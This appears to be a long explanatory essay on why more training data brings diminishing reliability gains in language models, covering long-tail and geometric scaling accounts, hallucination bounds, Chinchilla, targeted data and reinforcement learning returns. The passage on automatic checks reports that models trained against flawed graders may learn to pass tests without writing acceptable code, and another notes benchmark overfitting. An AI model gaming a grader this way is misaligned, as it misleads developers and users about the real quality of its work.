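Bhatia's model had nothing to transfer from, but a web-trained model's training text includes rules, beginners' guides and many other puzzles, so it may handle an easy board even if that text contained few like it. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 forum essay, describes web-trained models of the time failing a sliding-puzzle problem. The essay says that training on such tasks would certainly fix the failures, but it treats them as a sign of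 weak transfer. If so much other training had not taught the models something this simple, it argues, they might not be capable of truly novel reasoning.

Newer models have weakened that argument. Math Misery?'s *Can your AI solve this HexSum (5, 20) Maze puzzle?* (September 2026) presented a number maze on a hexagonal board with its own rules. Claude Fable 5.1 solved it by writing a program in C. ChatGPT gave up, though the puzzle's author suspected it had run out of time. This was an informal test of a single puzzle, but it shows that a model can handle rare cases by writing a program, an option Bhatia's model did not have. A correct program treats common and rare inputs alike, which is why McCoy and colleagues suggested running code as a possible remedy for o1's sensitivity to probability.

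The same approach works on a much larger scale. In *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*, Healey (2026) used Claude agents to write a program for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Healey directed the work but wrote none of the code. Over 14 days, the agents produced a solver that beats every published one on both standard sets of levels and solved 24 levels that no program had solved before. An agent that can write such a solver does not need to have trained on every kind of board.

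Writing a program helps only when the model recognizes that it needs one and can state the problem precisely. It is less useful for judging which coffee mugs in a picture have steam rising from them. The leading models failed inconsistently on Humanity's First Exam, which looks more like GPT-4's unreliable decoding than the puzzle model's complete failure on nearly solved boards. But frequency has not been shown to explain these failures, because most of the exam's errors involved images, and the experiments on ciphers, sums and grammar used only text.

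Fable 5.2 still made simple errors on the exam, where researchers looked for them and repeated each question. Two weeks before the exam came out, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may well match what most users see in everyday use.

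## Why does more of the same data bring smaller and smaller gains?

Suppose the company training a model on its customer emails finds that the model needs 100 examples of a kind of email to handle it reliably. The first million emails contain about 100 from heirs. To get 100 examples of a kind ten times rarer, the company needs ten million emails, and nearly all of them will be of kinds the model already handles. As the kinds the model still fails on get rarer, the company has to collect more emails of familiar kinds to find enough examples.

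### The long-tail calculation

We can number the kinds of case from most common to rarest and assume that kind *i* makes up a share c × i^−(1+a) of all cases, where *c* makes the shares add up to 1 and *a* sets how fast they shrink. A small *a* means a heavy tail, with rare kinds making up much of the total. Researchers call this pattern a power law or Zipf distribution, and word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow it.

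Assume also that the model masters a kind once it has trained on *m* examples of it. It then gets every case of that kind right, and until then it gets every one wrong. The error rate after *n* random examples follows in four steps:

1. Kind *i* has appeared about n × c × i^−(1+a) times.
2. The rarest kind the model has mastered, number *k*, has appeared about *m* times. Setting n × c × k^−(1+a) equal to *m* gives k = (cn/m)^(1/(1+a)).
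3. The error rate is the combined share of all kinds rarer than *k*, which comes to about (c/a) × k^−a.
4. Putting the value of *k* from step 2 into step 3 gives an error rate proportional to n^(−a/(1+a)).

A tenfold cut in the error rate, or one nine, therefore takes 10^((1+a)/a) times as much data.

With a = 1, the error falls as n^(−1/2), so each additional nine of reliability requires 100 times more data. This is because the model must learn ten times as many kinds of email, and the rarest of them is 100 times rarer than before. If it needs 100 examples of each kind, it can learn the 78 most common kinds from a million emails, which leaves an error rate of about 0.8%. Increasing the data to a hundred million emails raises the number of kinds to about 780 and lowers the error rate to about 0.08%.

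With a = 0.5, the tail is heavier, so cutting the error rate tenfold means learning 100 times as many kinds. The error falls as n^(−1/3), so each tenfold cut requires 1,000 times as much data. A million emails leave an error rate of about 5%, and reducing it to 0.5% takes about a billion.

In both examples, each doubling of the data removes a fixed fraction of the remaining errors. With a = 1 that fraction is about 29%, so a doubling lowers the failure rate by 2.9 percentage points when the model fails 10% of the time, but by only 0.03 points when it fails 0.1% of the time.

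The number of examples needed per kind, *m*, does not affect the exponent. A model that learns each kind from 10 examples instead of 100 needs a tenth of the data to reach any given error rate, but cutting that error rate tenfold still takes 100 times as much data (or 1,000 times as much, with the heavier tail).

### From memorizing photographs to a scaling law

The idea came from an attempt to explain why image classifiers often fit their training photographs almost perfectly, including the atypical ones. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) attributed this to a long tail of rare "subpopulations", such as a particular species of bird photographed from an unusual angle. When a training set has only one photograph from a subpopulation, there is no way to tell from the training set whether that subpopulation is moderately rare or so rare that it will never come up again.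 Memorizing the photograph's label improves accuracy if the subpopulation does come up again, and doesn't reduce it otherwise.

Feldman worked through an example with 50,000 kinds of example and 50,000 training examples, where the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples would be the only one of their kind. A learner that did not fit its training examples well would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner.

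Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, used this kind of reasoning to derive a learning curve. His learner is a lookup table that gets a case right only if it has seen it before, so one example is enough (m = 1). Its error falls as a power law with exponent a/(1+a). He also showed that this result depends on the shape of the tail. If there are finitely many kinds of case, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. When Hutter applied the model to the first 20,469 words of a book, the error followed a power law reasonably well at first and then fell faster, because the text had a finite number of different words.

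Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" for deep learning, though he thought it captured a true reason for the observed curves. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) brought it closer to real networks by replacing kinds of case with "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. They assumed that a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn each quantum.

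The researchers first tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a network had to report whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with a = 0.4, for which the formula implies about 3,000 times as much data for each additional nine of reliability. As the training set grew from 10,000 examples to five million, the average loss fell smoothly, but on individual subtasks the networks went abruptly from failure to success, roughly in order of how common the subtasks were. Simulations in a later related paper, *Effective Frontiers* (2026), matched the same exponent for tails of several different weights.

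Real language models fit the theory less neatly. When Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, most tokens became easier to predict at several model sizes rather than at just one. They suggested that most predictions draw on several skills, but acknowledged that learning might be gradual instead. They also grouped 10,000 of one model's correct predictions by the parameters involved, to estimate how often the model used each skill. The frequencies fell with an exponent of about −1.24, against the −1.08 they expected. Their method had an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only weak evidence for it.

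### When one kind helps with another

The calculation assumes that nothing the model learns about one kind helps it with another. This is its most important and least realistic assumption, because language models do transfer what they learn.

Transfer could reduce the amount of data needed for each nine. Suppose a = 1 and everything learned so far makes new kinds easier, so that a kind ten times further down the list needs only about a third as many examples. Each nine then requires about 32 times as much data instead of 100. If such a kind needs only a tenth as many examples, each nine requires ten times as much.

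Children seem to need fewer examples to learn a new word as they get older. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates how often children have heard a word by the time they can say it. Within each class of words, that number drops exponentially with age. According to the paper's title, language models do not show the same acceleration. For vocabulary, at least, it may be fair to assume that models need a roughly fixed number of examples of each kind, although this is a poor approximation for children.

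*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that transfer can also happen when a model combines rare examples it has memorized in ways that never appeared in its training data. If a model has memorized 100 rare ingredients and 100 rare cooking methods, it may handle many of the 10,000 pairs without training on each one. Counting every pair as a separate kind would then greatly overstate how much data the model needs.

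The other assumptions mostly make the calculation too optimistic. They are that the model has room for everything it learns, never forgets, and always trains on fresh examples. Developers who run out of fresh text can repeat what they have, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which applies the quanta model to limited data, points out that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills. If the company trained on its million emails ten times, it would still have only 100 emails from heirs.

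### Estimating what the data has missed

The calculation needs a value for *a*, which nobody knows for most real tasks. A method from Alan Turing, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1953, avoids this problem in the simplest case, where one example is enough. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the share of cases in a sample that are the only one of their kind, and it approximates the chance that the next case will be of a kind not in the sample. If 2,000 of a million emails are each the only one of their kind, the next email has about a 0.2% chance of being of a new kind.

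To see why this works, we can consider a kind with probability *p*. The chance that it is missing from *n* examples and then turns up in the next one is p(1−p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once among the *n* examples is np(1−p)^(n−1). Dividing by *n* gives its expected contribution to the share of one-off cases, p(1−p)^(n−1). For any rare kind, this contribution is almost identical to the first chance, and the totals over all kinds are almost identical too. The total of the first chance over all kinds is exactly the error rate of Hutter's lookup table.

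In Feldman's example, 17% of the examples are one-offs, so the estimate is that about 17% of new cases will be of unseen kinds. A learner guessing among ten equally likely labels gets nine-tenths of those cases wrong, for an overall error rate of about 15%. This is the same as Feldman's figure for the best possible learner.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) applied this estimate to false statements by language models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where one person's can't be inferred from another's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once matter because they indicate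 how many others are missing from the training data, not because the model forgets them.

Their theorem holds with at least 99% probability over the random choice of facts and training examples:

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples that are one-offs, *W* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. For birthdays, *W* is 364. With 100 million examples and *s* = 20%, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so the error rate is at least about 18% minus δ.

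The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model assigns to all answers above a certain probability threshold with how often those answers occur in the training data. In a calibrated model the two match, so δ is zero. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

The bound can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and colleagues prove that an efficient, perfectly calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate close to the share of one-offs. The bound also applies only to a model that stays calibrated to its training text. Further training can make a model answer "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in that text. The model is then miscalibrated in this sense, but it can avoid the errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that false statements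 are inevitable.

An experiment with n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it, supports the basic relation. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the share of one-off facts rose from 0% to 100%. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the rate in some cases by making the model miscalibrated. These models are far simpler than a chatbot, so the experiment mainly checks the mathematics.

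For arbitrary facts, more of the same data lowers the bound only as fast as it lowers the share of one-offs. If the frequencies of the facts follow a power law, that share falls as n^(−a/(1+a)), so the same hundredfold and thousandfold increases in data are needed here.

### An explanation from geometry

A second argument for diminishing returns doesn't depend on rare cases. Suppose we estimate the temperature at any point from the nearest weather stations. Halving the distance between stations takes twice as many along a road, four times as many across a flat region, and eight times as many if altitude also matters. Similarly, when cases vary in *d* independent ways, halving the distance between neighboring examples takes 2^d times as many examples.

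*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) argues that neural networks face this problem. A network represents each input as a point in a space with very many dimensions, but the points lie close to a surface, or manifold, with far fewer. The network makes predictions by interpolating between points on this manifold. Sharma and Kaplan asked how finely a network with a given number of parameters can divide the manifold, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the argument to the amount of data.

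With *D* training examples, the typical distance from a new case to its nearest neighbor shrinks as D^(−1/d). The loss usually falls faster than the distance. If the network approximates a smooth curve with straight pieces, halving the length of the pieces cuts the error to a quarter and a squared-error loss to a sixteenth, so the loss falls as D^(−4/d).

The two explanations can produce curves of the same shape:

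| Data needed for a tenfold cut in error or loss | Long tail | Geometry |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 times more | a = 1 | d = 8 |
| 1,000 times more | a = 0.5 | d = 12 |
| 10 billion times more | a ≈ 0.11 | d = 40 |

A learning curve for average error therefore can't show which explanation is right. The two explanations differ in where the errors occur. In the long-tail account, the model is perfect on common kinds of cases and fails on rare ones, and new data helps only with kinds slightly rarer than those it has already learned. In the geometric account, every prediction is slightly off, and new data improves all of them a little as the nearest training examples get closer to each case. Training on one case also improves predictions on similar ones, which the basic long-tail calculation rules out.

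A long tail and a large number of dimensions also need different remedies. A developer can collect examples of the kinds missing from a long tail, but with many dimensions there is no short list of missing kinds to collect.

Sharma and Kaplan tested their theory by training small networks to imitate others whose number of inputs they controlled. The results closely matched the predicted exponent of 4/d. The match was poor for language models, whose loss fell with model size at a rate that implied about 53 dimensions, while direct measurement of a GPT-type model's internal activity gave at least 90. This doesn't refute the theory, which allows faster improvement than 4/d when the thing to be learned has a simple structure, but it makes the prediction much less useful for text. Bahri and colleagues also found a good match in artificial tasks and a less clear one on standard image collections.

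*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) argues that the geometric explanation does not seem to apply to sequences of separate tokens, which have no obvious manifold. This objection is not decisive, because Sharma and Kaplan looked for the manifold in the network's internal activity rather than in the text.

Both explanations may hold in different circumstances. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) models data as clusters of very different sizes, each with its own pattern. If the patterns are easy to learn, the main obstacle is that small clusters may be missing from the training data, as in the long-tail account. If they are hard, the geometry within each cluster matters more. The model trained on the 15-puzzle looks like a long-tail case, since it is nearly perfect on common boards but fails on the rarest.

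Neither explanation had predicted the exponent for a real language model from the text alone. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) did so in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, using two measurable properties of text: how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the model uses more of the preceding text. Without any adjustable numbers, their formula closely matched the learning curves of models they trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. The formula doesn't involve rare kinds or dimensions, so the power law is better established than the reason for it.

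### Chinchilla and the limits of average loss

Developers usually describe these returns with a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which used more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters:

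L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the average loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of data grows. *E* is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset are, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which word follows "My sister's name is".

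"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" concludes that a developer should double the training tokens whenever the model doubles in size. The paper tests this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that used the same computing budget as Gopher but trained on four times as much data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times its size.

The equation has held up better than its original fitted values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and found that the published values did not match the underlying data. Margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required over 600,000 experiments, while the original team probably ran fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with the advice to scale data and parameters together.

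To see how the formula produces diminishing returns, suppose, with invented numbers, that *E* is 1.7, the data term is 0.2, β is 0.3 and the model is so large that the parameter term is negligible. Ten times as much data halves the data term to 0.1, but total loss falls only from 1.9 to 1.8, or about 5%. With enough data and parameters, *E* makes up almost all of the loss. Extrapolating the formula then no longer helps developers choose between training plans, as *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes.

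A model's error rate on a task can fall to zero even when its average loss cannot. The next word after "My sister's name is" may be impossible to predict, but "17 × 23 =" has one correct continuation, and the formula allows a model to get it right every time.

Average loss also barely reflects performance on rare tasks. Suppose the answers to some task make up one in a million tokens, and the probability the model gives the right answer rises from 50% to 99.9%. Its error rate on the task falls from one in two to one in 1,000, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0000007, which is too small to see on a graph of the loss.

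Most of the loss comes from tokens that the model predicts badly. In the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues found that losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the average. Tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits contributed the most, meaning the model had given the correct token a probability between about 3% and 0.1%. Average loss may therefore fall because the model guesses better on hard-to-predict text, with no change on easy tasks that it nearly always gets right.

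In practice, loss is only loosely related to performance on particular tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stays the same. According to the review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same data that reach the same loss have similar capabilities, even if their sizes and designs differ. The long-tail account may explain why. The mixture of data determines the order in which kinds of example become common enough to learn, so two models with the same mixture and equal loss have probably learned about the same kinds.

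Repeating a small dataset can even reduce a model's knowledge while its loss improves. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports training a one-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over documents about particular people, places and other entities. The model's loss on text fell and then leveled off, but its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

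### Counting how often a fact appears

The most direct way to test the long-tail account is to count how often a fact occurs in the training data and check whether the model knows it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues did this for trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). They counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten of these documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase.

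Rare facts might be harder for some other reason, so the researchers ran two checks. People who had the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests those questions were not harder in themselves. The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal, which is good evidence that frequency was a cause. The document counts were rough. In a manual check, only about 60% of the counted documents contained any useful information.

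Kandpal and colleagues' results also suggested that five times as much data would usually bring only small gains. Text from other sources would do little better, because facts that were rare in one large collection were usually rare in the others. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the facts' document counts ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A developer who adds a new web collection may therefore be adding more of the same kind of data without realizing it.

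BLOOM is long out of date, but the same relation appears in newer experiments. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of small models, each an exactly known number of times. Accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 or so appearances and leveled off at around 1,000. It didn't jump at any single count, so a sharp threshold of *m* examples is a simplification.

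Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested 38 models, including much larger ones. They asked each model for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They used the number of scholarly works on each topic as a stand-in for its frequency in the training data. In 37 of the 38 models, references tended to be better for topics with more scholarly works.

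The best performer, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, to score 0.90 on the rural topic from memory. This estimate extends the fitted curve far beyond the models they tested, so the exact number is less certain than the conclusion that the model would have to be much larger.

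Larger models also correctly recalled less-cited papers. The typical paper recalled correctly by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. This is what the long-tail account predicts, since further progress comes from rarer items once a model has learned the common ones. But the study is observational, and model size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation among the 16 models in the main analysis. Differences in training could explain much of the rest.

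Seeing a fact often in training also doesn't guarantee that a model can recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. Leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Less popular facts were harder to retrieve even when stored, so rarity still matters, but the remedy may be better retrieval rather than more copies of the fact.

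The form in which a fact appears in training data matters, as well as how often it appears. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), a model trained on plain statements of places' capitals could complete such statements with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy was 0.2% when it had to give the same capitals in a list. A second model received identical training on those facts but had earlier practiced with five different forms of request, and it scored 97% on the list. More copies of the plain statements would have done little for the first model, which already knew the facts in that form. The second model's earlier practice carried over to facts it learned later, and the long-tail calculation leaves out this kind of transfer.

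## Can data aimed at the failures close the gaps?

Most of a second million emails would resemble ones the model already answers well. A developer could instead find the cases the model gets wrong and train it on more examples of them. In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Leandro von Werra, a researcher at Hugging Face, argues that models do well on tasks they have trained on and tend to fail on new ones. On this view, the frontier is jagged because training data covers some tasks better than others, and a gap closes once someone supplies enough good data for it.

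### Gaps in ability as gaps in data

Von Werra's evidence is mostly historical. Early language models were good at things that are common on the web, such as recipes, gift ideas and news summaries, but they could not program, do mathematics or do basic reasoning. The web had some material on these subjects, but good material was scarce and the early training sets were crude.

Programming was the first big success, which von Werra credits to the amount of data rather than the tidy structure of the problems. GitHub and similar sites hold a large share of the code ever written, along with a record of how programmers work, including each change, bug report and discussion of a proposed fix. By his count, GitHub's 28 million public projects produce more than a billion saved changes and 500 million accepted proposals a year. Models improved quickly once developers cleaned up this record and trained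 on more of it.

Mathematics came next, progressing from grade-school problems like those in GSM8K to olympiad questions. Von Werra attributes part of the progress to larger models but most of it to better datasets. Developers searched the web for university exercises and revisited some sites to check for good material they had missed. For Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba collected up to a trillion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by other models.

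Text written by models can make poor training data because models repeat themselves. When von Werra asked Claude for stories about a historic event, three out of four were about the Lighthouse of Alexandria. To get around this, he says, a developer can give the model a source to work from, such as a Wikipedia article, or keep only the outputs that pass a check. Once one model has a skill, others can learn it by training on its outputs, which is called distillation.

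This history can't separate the effect of data from everything else that changed in the same years, including model size and training methods. The argument is also hard to refute, because its supporters can attribute any remaining gap to missing data. A fair test would add or remove data on one subject and keep everything else the same.

### How much choosing the examples saves

In the long-tail calculation, with a = 1 and 100 examples needed per kind, the model had to learn roughly 780 kinds of email to reach an error rate of 0.08%, which took a hundred million random emails. With exactly 100 emails of each of those kinds, the company would need only about 78,000.

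The next nine still requires ten times as many kinds, but because the company no longer adds examples of familiar kinds, it now needs ten times as many examples instead of 100 times. In general, the error falls as n^(−a) with chosen examples and as n^(−a/(1+a)) with random ones. With the heavier tail of a = 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as many chosen examples, compared with 1,000 times as many random ones.

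For some problems, choosing examples deliberately reduces the number needed by much more. Suppose refunds above a certain amount need a manager's approval, and the model has to work out the limit from examples. With random past refunds, ten times as many examples reduce the uncertainty only about tenfold. The company could instead ask each time whether approval is needed for an amount halfway between the largest refund known to be below the limit and the smallest known to be above it. Each answer halves the uncertainty, so ten answers reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

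Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) developed a theory of this kind in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, for a simple classifier trained on a selected part of a larger dataset. If the developer keeps the examples closest to the boundary between categories, the error can fall faster than a power law in the number of examples kept. In principle, it can fall exponentially if the developer discards a growing share as the dataset grows. When data is scarce, keeping the easy examples works better, because the classifier still has to learn roughly where the boundary is. The error also fell faster than the usual power law in the researchers' experiments with image classifiers.

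Aiming data at failures depends on knowing which examples the model needs, and failures get harder to find as they get rarer. A tester can expect to find 100 failures in 1,000 attempts if the model succeeds 90% of the time, but needs 100,000 attempts if it succeeds 99.9% of the time. Someone or something also has to judge every attempt. To find 100 emails of the 780th most common kind, the company would still have to search about a hundred million emails, though it would train on very few of them. It can avoid the search only if it can produce the rare cases directly, as a program can produce easy boards for the 15-puzzle.

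Developers often use benchmarks to find gaps, but von Werra warns that a model can become too closely fitted to the type and format of a benchmark's questions. It then scores well and disappoints its users. He expects large AI companies to have private tests based on real conversations, which would be a better guide.

### One failure at a time

Sceptics accept much of this history but draw a less hopeful conclusion. They think that in 2025 models improved mainly at what developers had explicitly trained them for, such as programming and reading images, and not hugely at anything else. If so, training brought more tasks in-distribution without teaching models to generalize very far. Von Werra would partly agree, since he also sees no notable signs of generalization. They differ more over how many gaps there are and what it costs to fill each one.

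Closing the gaps this way could take a lot of labor. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) discusses how companies make reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices a task and a program scores the result. According to Reed, an engineer at Mechanize, one of these companies, builds each environment by spending a week on one failure observed in a leading model. Reed doubts that AI companies can reach superintelligence in every field this way.

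If an engineer needs a week to build an environment that fixes one kind of failure, fixing 1,000 kinds would take about 20 years of work, and fixing 100,000 would take about 2,000 years. A large AI company can easily afford 20 years of an engineer's work and could probably afford 2,000. But if kinds of failure follow a long tail with a = 1, each additional nine of reliability requires fixing ten times as many kinds. The total work would be much lower if one environment also fixed related failures, or if AI systems could build the environments themselves.

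Reed's second objection is that the data doesn't exist for most work. The web has plenty of job descriptions and advice, but few step-by-step records of someone doing the job. As he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a startup). A model trained on online guides can learn to write convincing advice about the card game Dominion without learning how to win it.

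Von Werra sees the same problem in science, where published papers leave out most of the failed experiments and discussions that led to the result. He thinks laboratories could fill this gap by recording more of the process or by building simulations. Reed thinks simulations won't be enough in fields where success depends on what customers want, because nobody knows what they want until they choose. He expects the missing data to come from using AI in real businesses, which is slow.

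Reed's argument that reinforcement learning generalizes poorly is weaker. His main reason is that AI companies haven't shown convincing evidence that it generalizes well.

### Why automatic checks matter

Targeted training is easiest when a program can check the answers. The same program can find the model's failures, filter out bad examples written by another model, and provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Von Werra gives the example of a model fixing a bug. The project's existing tests show whether the fix works, and the model can write extra tests, which is usually easier than writing the fix. No such program can tell whether an email to a dead customer's heir is accurate, tactful and in line with the company's policy, so a person has to read it.

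Automatic checks can also be wrong. Reed points to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. A model trained against such a grader may improve more at passing tests than at writing code that maintainers would accept.

Even a perfect check becomes less useful as the model gets more reliable. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each problem 16 times, and training compares each attempt with the average of the group. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, and the problem has no effect on the model. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting a useful mixture of successes and failures is:

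| Success rate on the problem | Chance that 16 attempts include both successes and failures |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 15% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% |
| 100% or 0% | 0% |

At a 99.9% success rate, the model learns something from only about one problem in 63, so nearly all of the computing goes to attempts from which it learns nothing. To reach 99.99%, a developer has to find harder variations of the problem or run many more attempts.

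The same difficulty arises with problems the model never solves. Developers can get around it by starting with easier problems and moving on to harder ones as the model improves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond what it could do before reinforcement learning.

### Returns from reinforcement learning

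The returns from this kind of training follow a different curve from those of pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring it, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Their longest run trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours on mathematics problems. They found that this formula fit the results well:

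R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here *R* is the average success rate, *R₀* the starting rate, *C* the amount of computing, and *A* the ceiling that the success rate approaches. *M* is the amount of computing that gives half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. For the team's best training recipe, *B* was about 2, so the model has made 90% of the possible gain at three times *M* and 99% at ten times *M*.

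Once the model is well past the midpoint, ten times as much computing therefore removes about 99% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. This is a far better return than random data gave in the long-tail calculation. But the ceiling may be well below 100%. In a comparison of training recipes, the best had a ceiling of 61%, so the model would still fail on 39% of attempts however long the training continued.

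In this experiment, the model made repeated passes over about 52,000 problems, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The ceiling therefore applies to this model and this set of problems. The experiment didn't test the effect of adding new kinds of problems.

Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling in several other ways. In an early version of the recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer reasoning also raised it. A much larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

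They also tested a simple form of data selection, dropping a problem from later passes once the model had solved it in at least 90% of its attempts. This raised the ceiling, as one would expect if easy problems mostly waste computing. But removing individual features from the finished recipe usually changed the ceiling very little, so this kind of selection may matter more for speed than for the final result.

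It can be hard to tell in advance whether a training run is close to its ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of their training runs, one that levels off and one that adds a constant gain each time compute doubles. The two were often nearly indistinguishable. When they continued to 350 steps, a model trained only on mathematics followed the steadily rising curve more closely, while one trained on both mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were good for mathematics but less reliable for programming and planning.

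Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from later training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's loss after pretraining was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. At least in chess, targeted practice therefore works better after broad training and does not replace it.

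### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often improves single-attempt scores. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after this training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to hundreds of attempts per problem. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the original models overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points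 at 128 attempts.

With that many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. The researchers therefore read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. Each model had solved 25 of these. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on that benchmark. However, Cheng and colleagues cite later work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison can change when only valid reasoning counts.

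Yue and colleagues found that training moved many problems close to a 100% success rate but also increased the number of problems the model never solved. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces this loss to problems that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes solves. Training can make the usual wrong answer more likely, until the model no longer produces the correct one.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a very small experiment that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls the result decisive, but changes this small in one such experiment can't settle the question.

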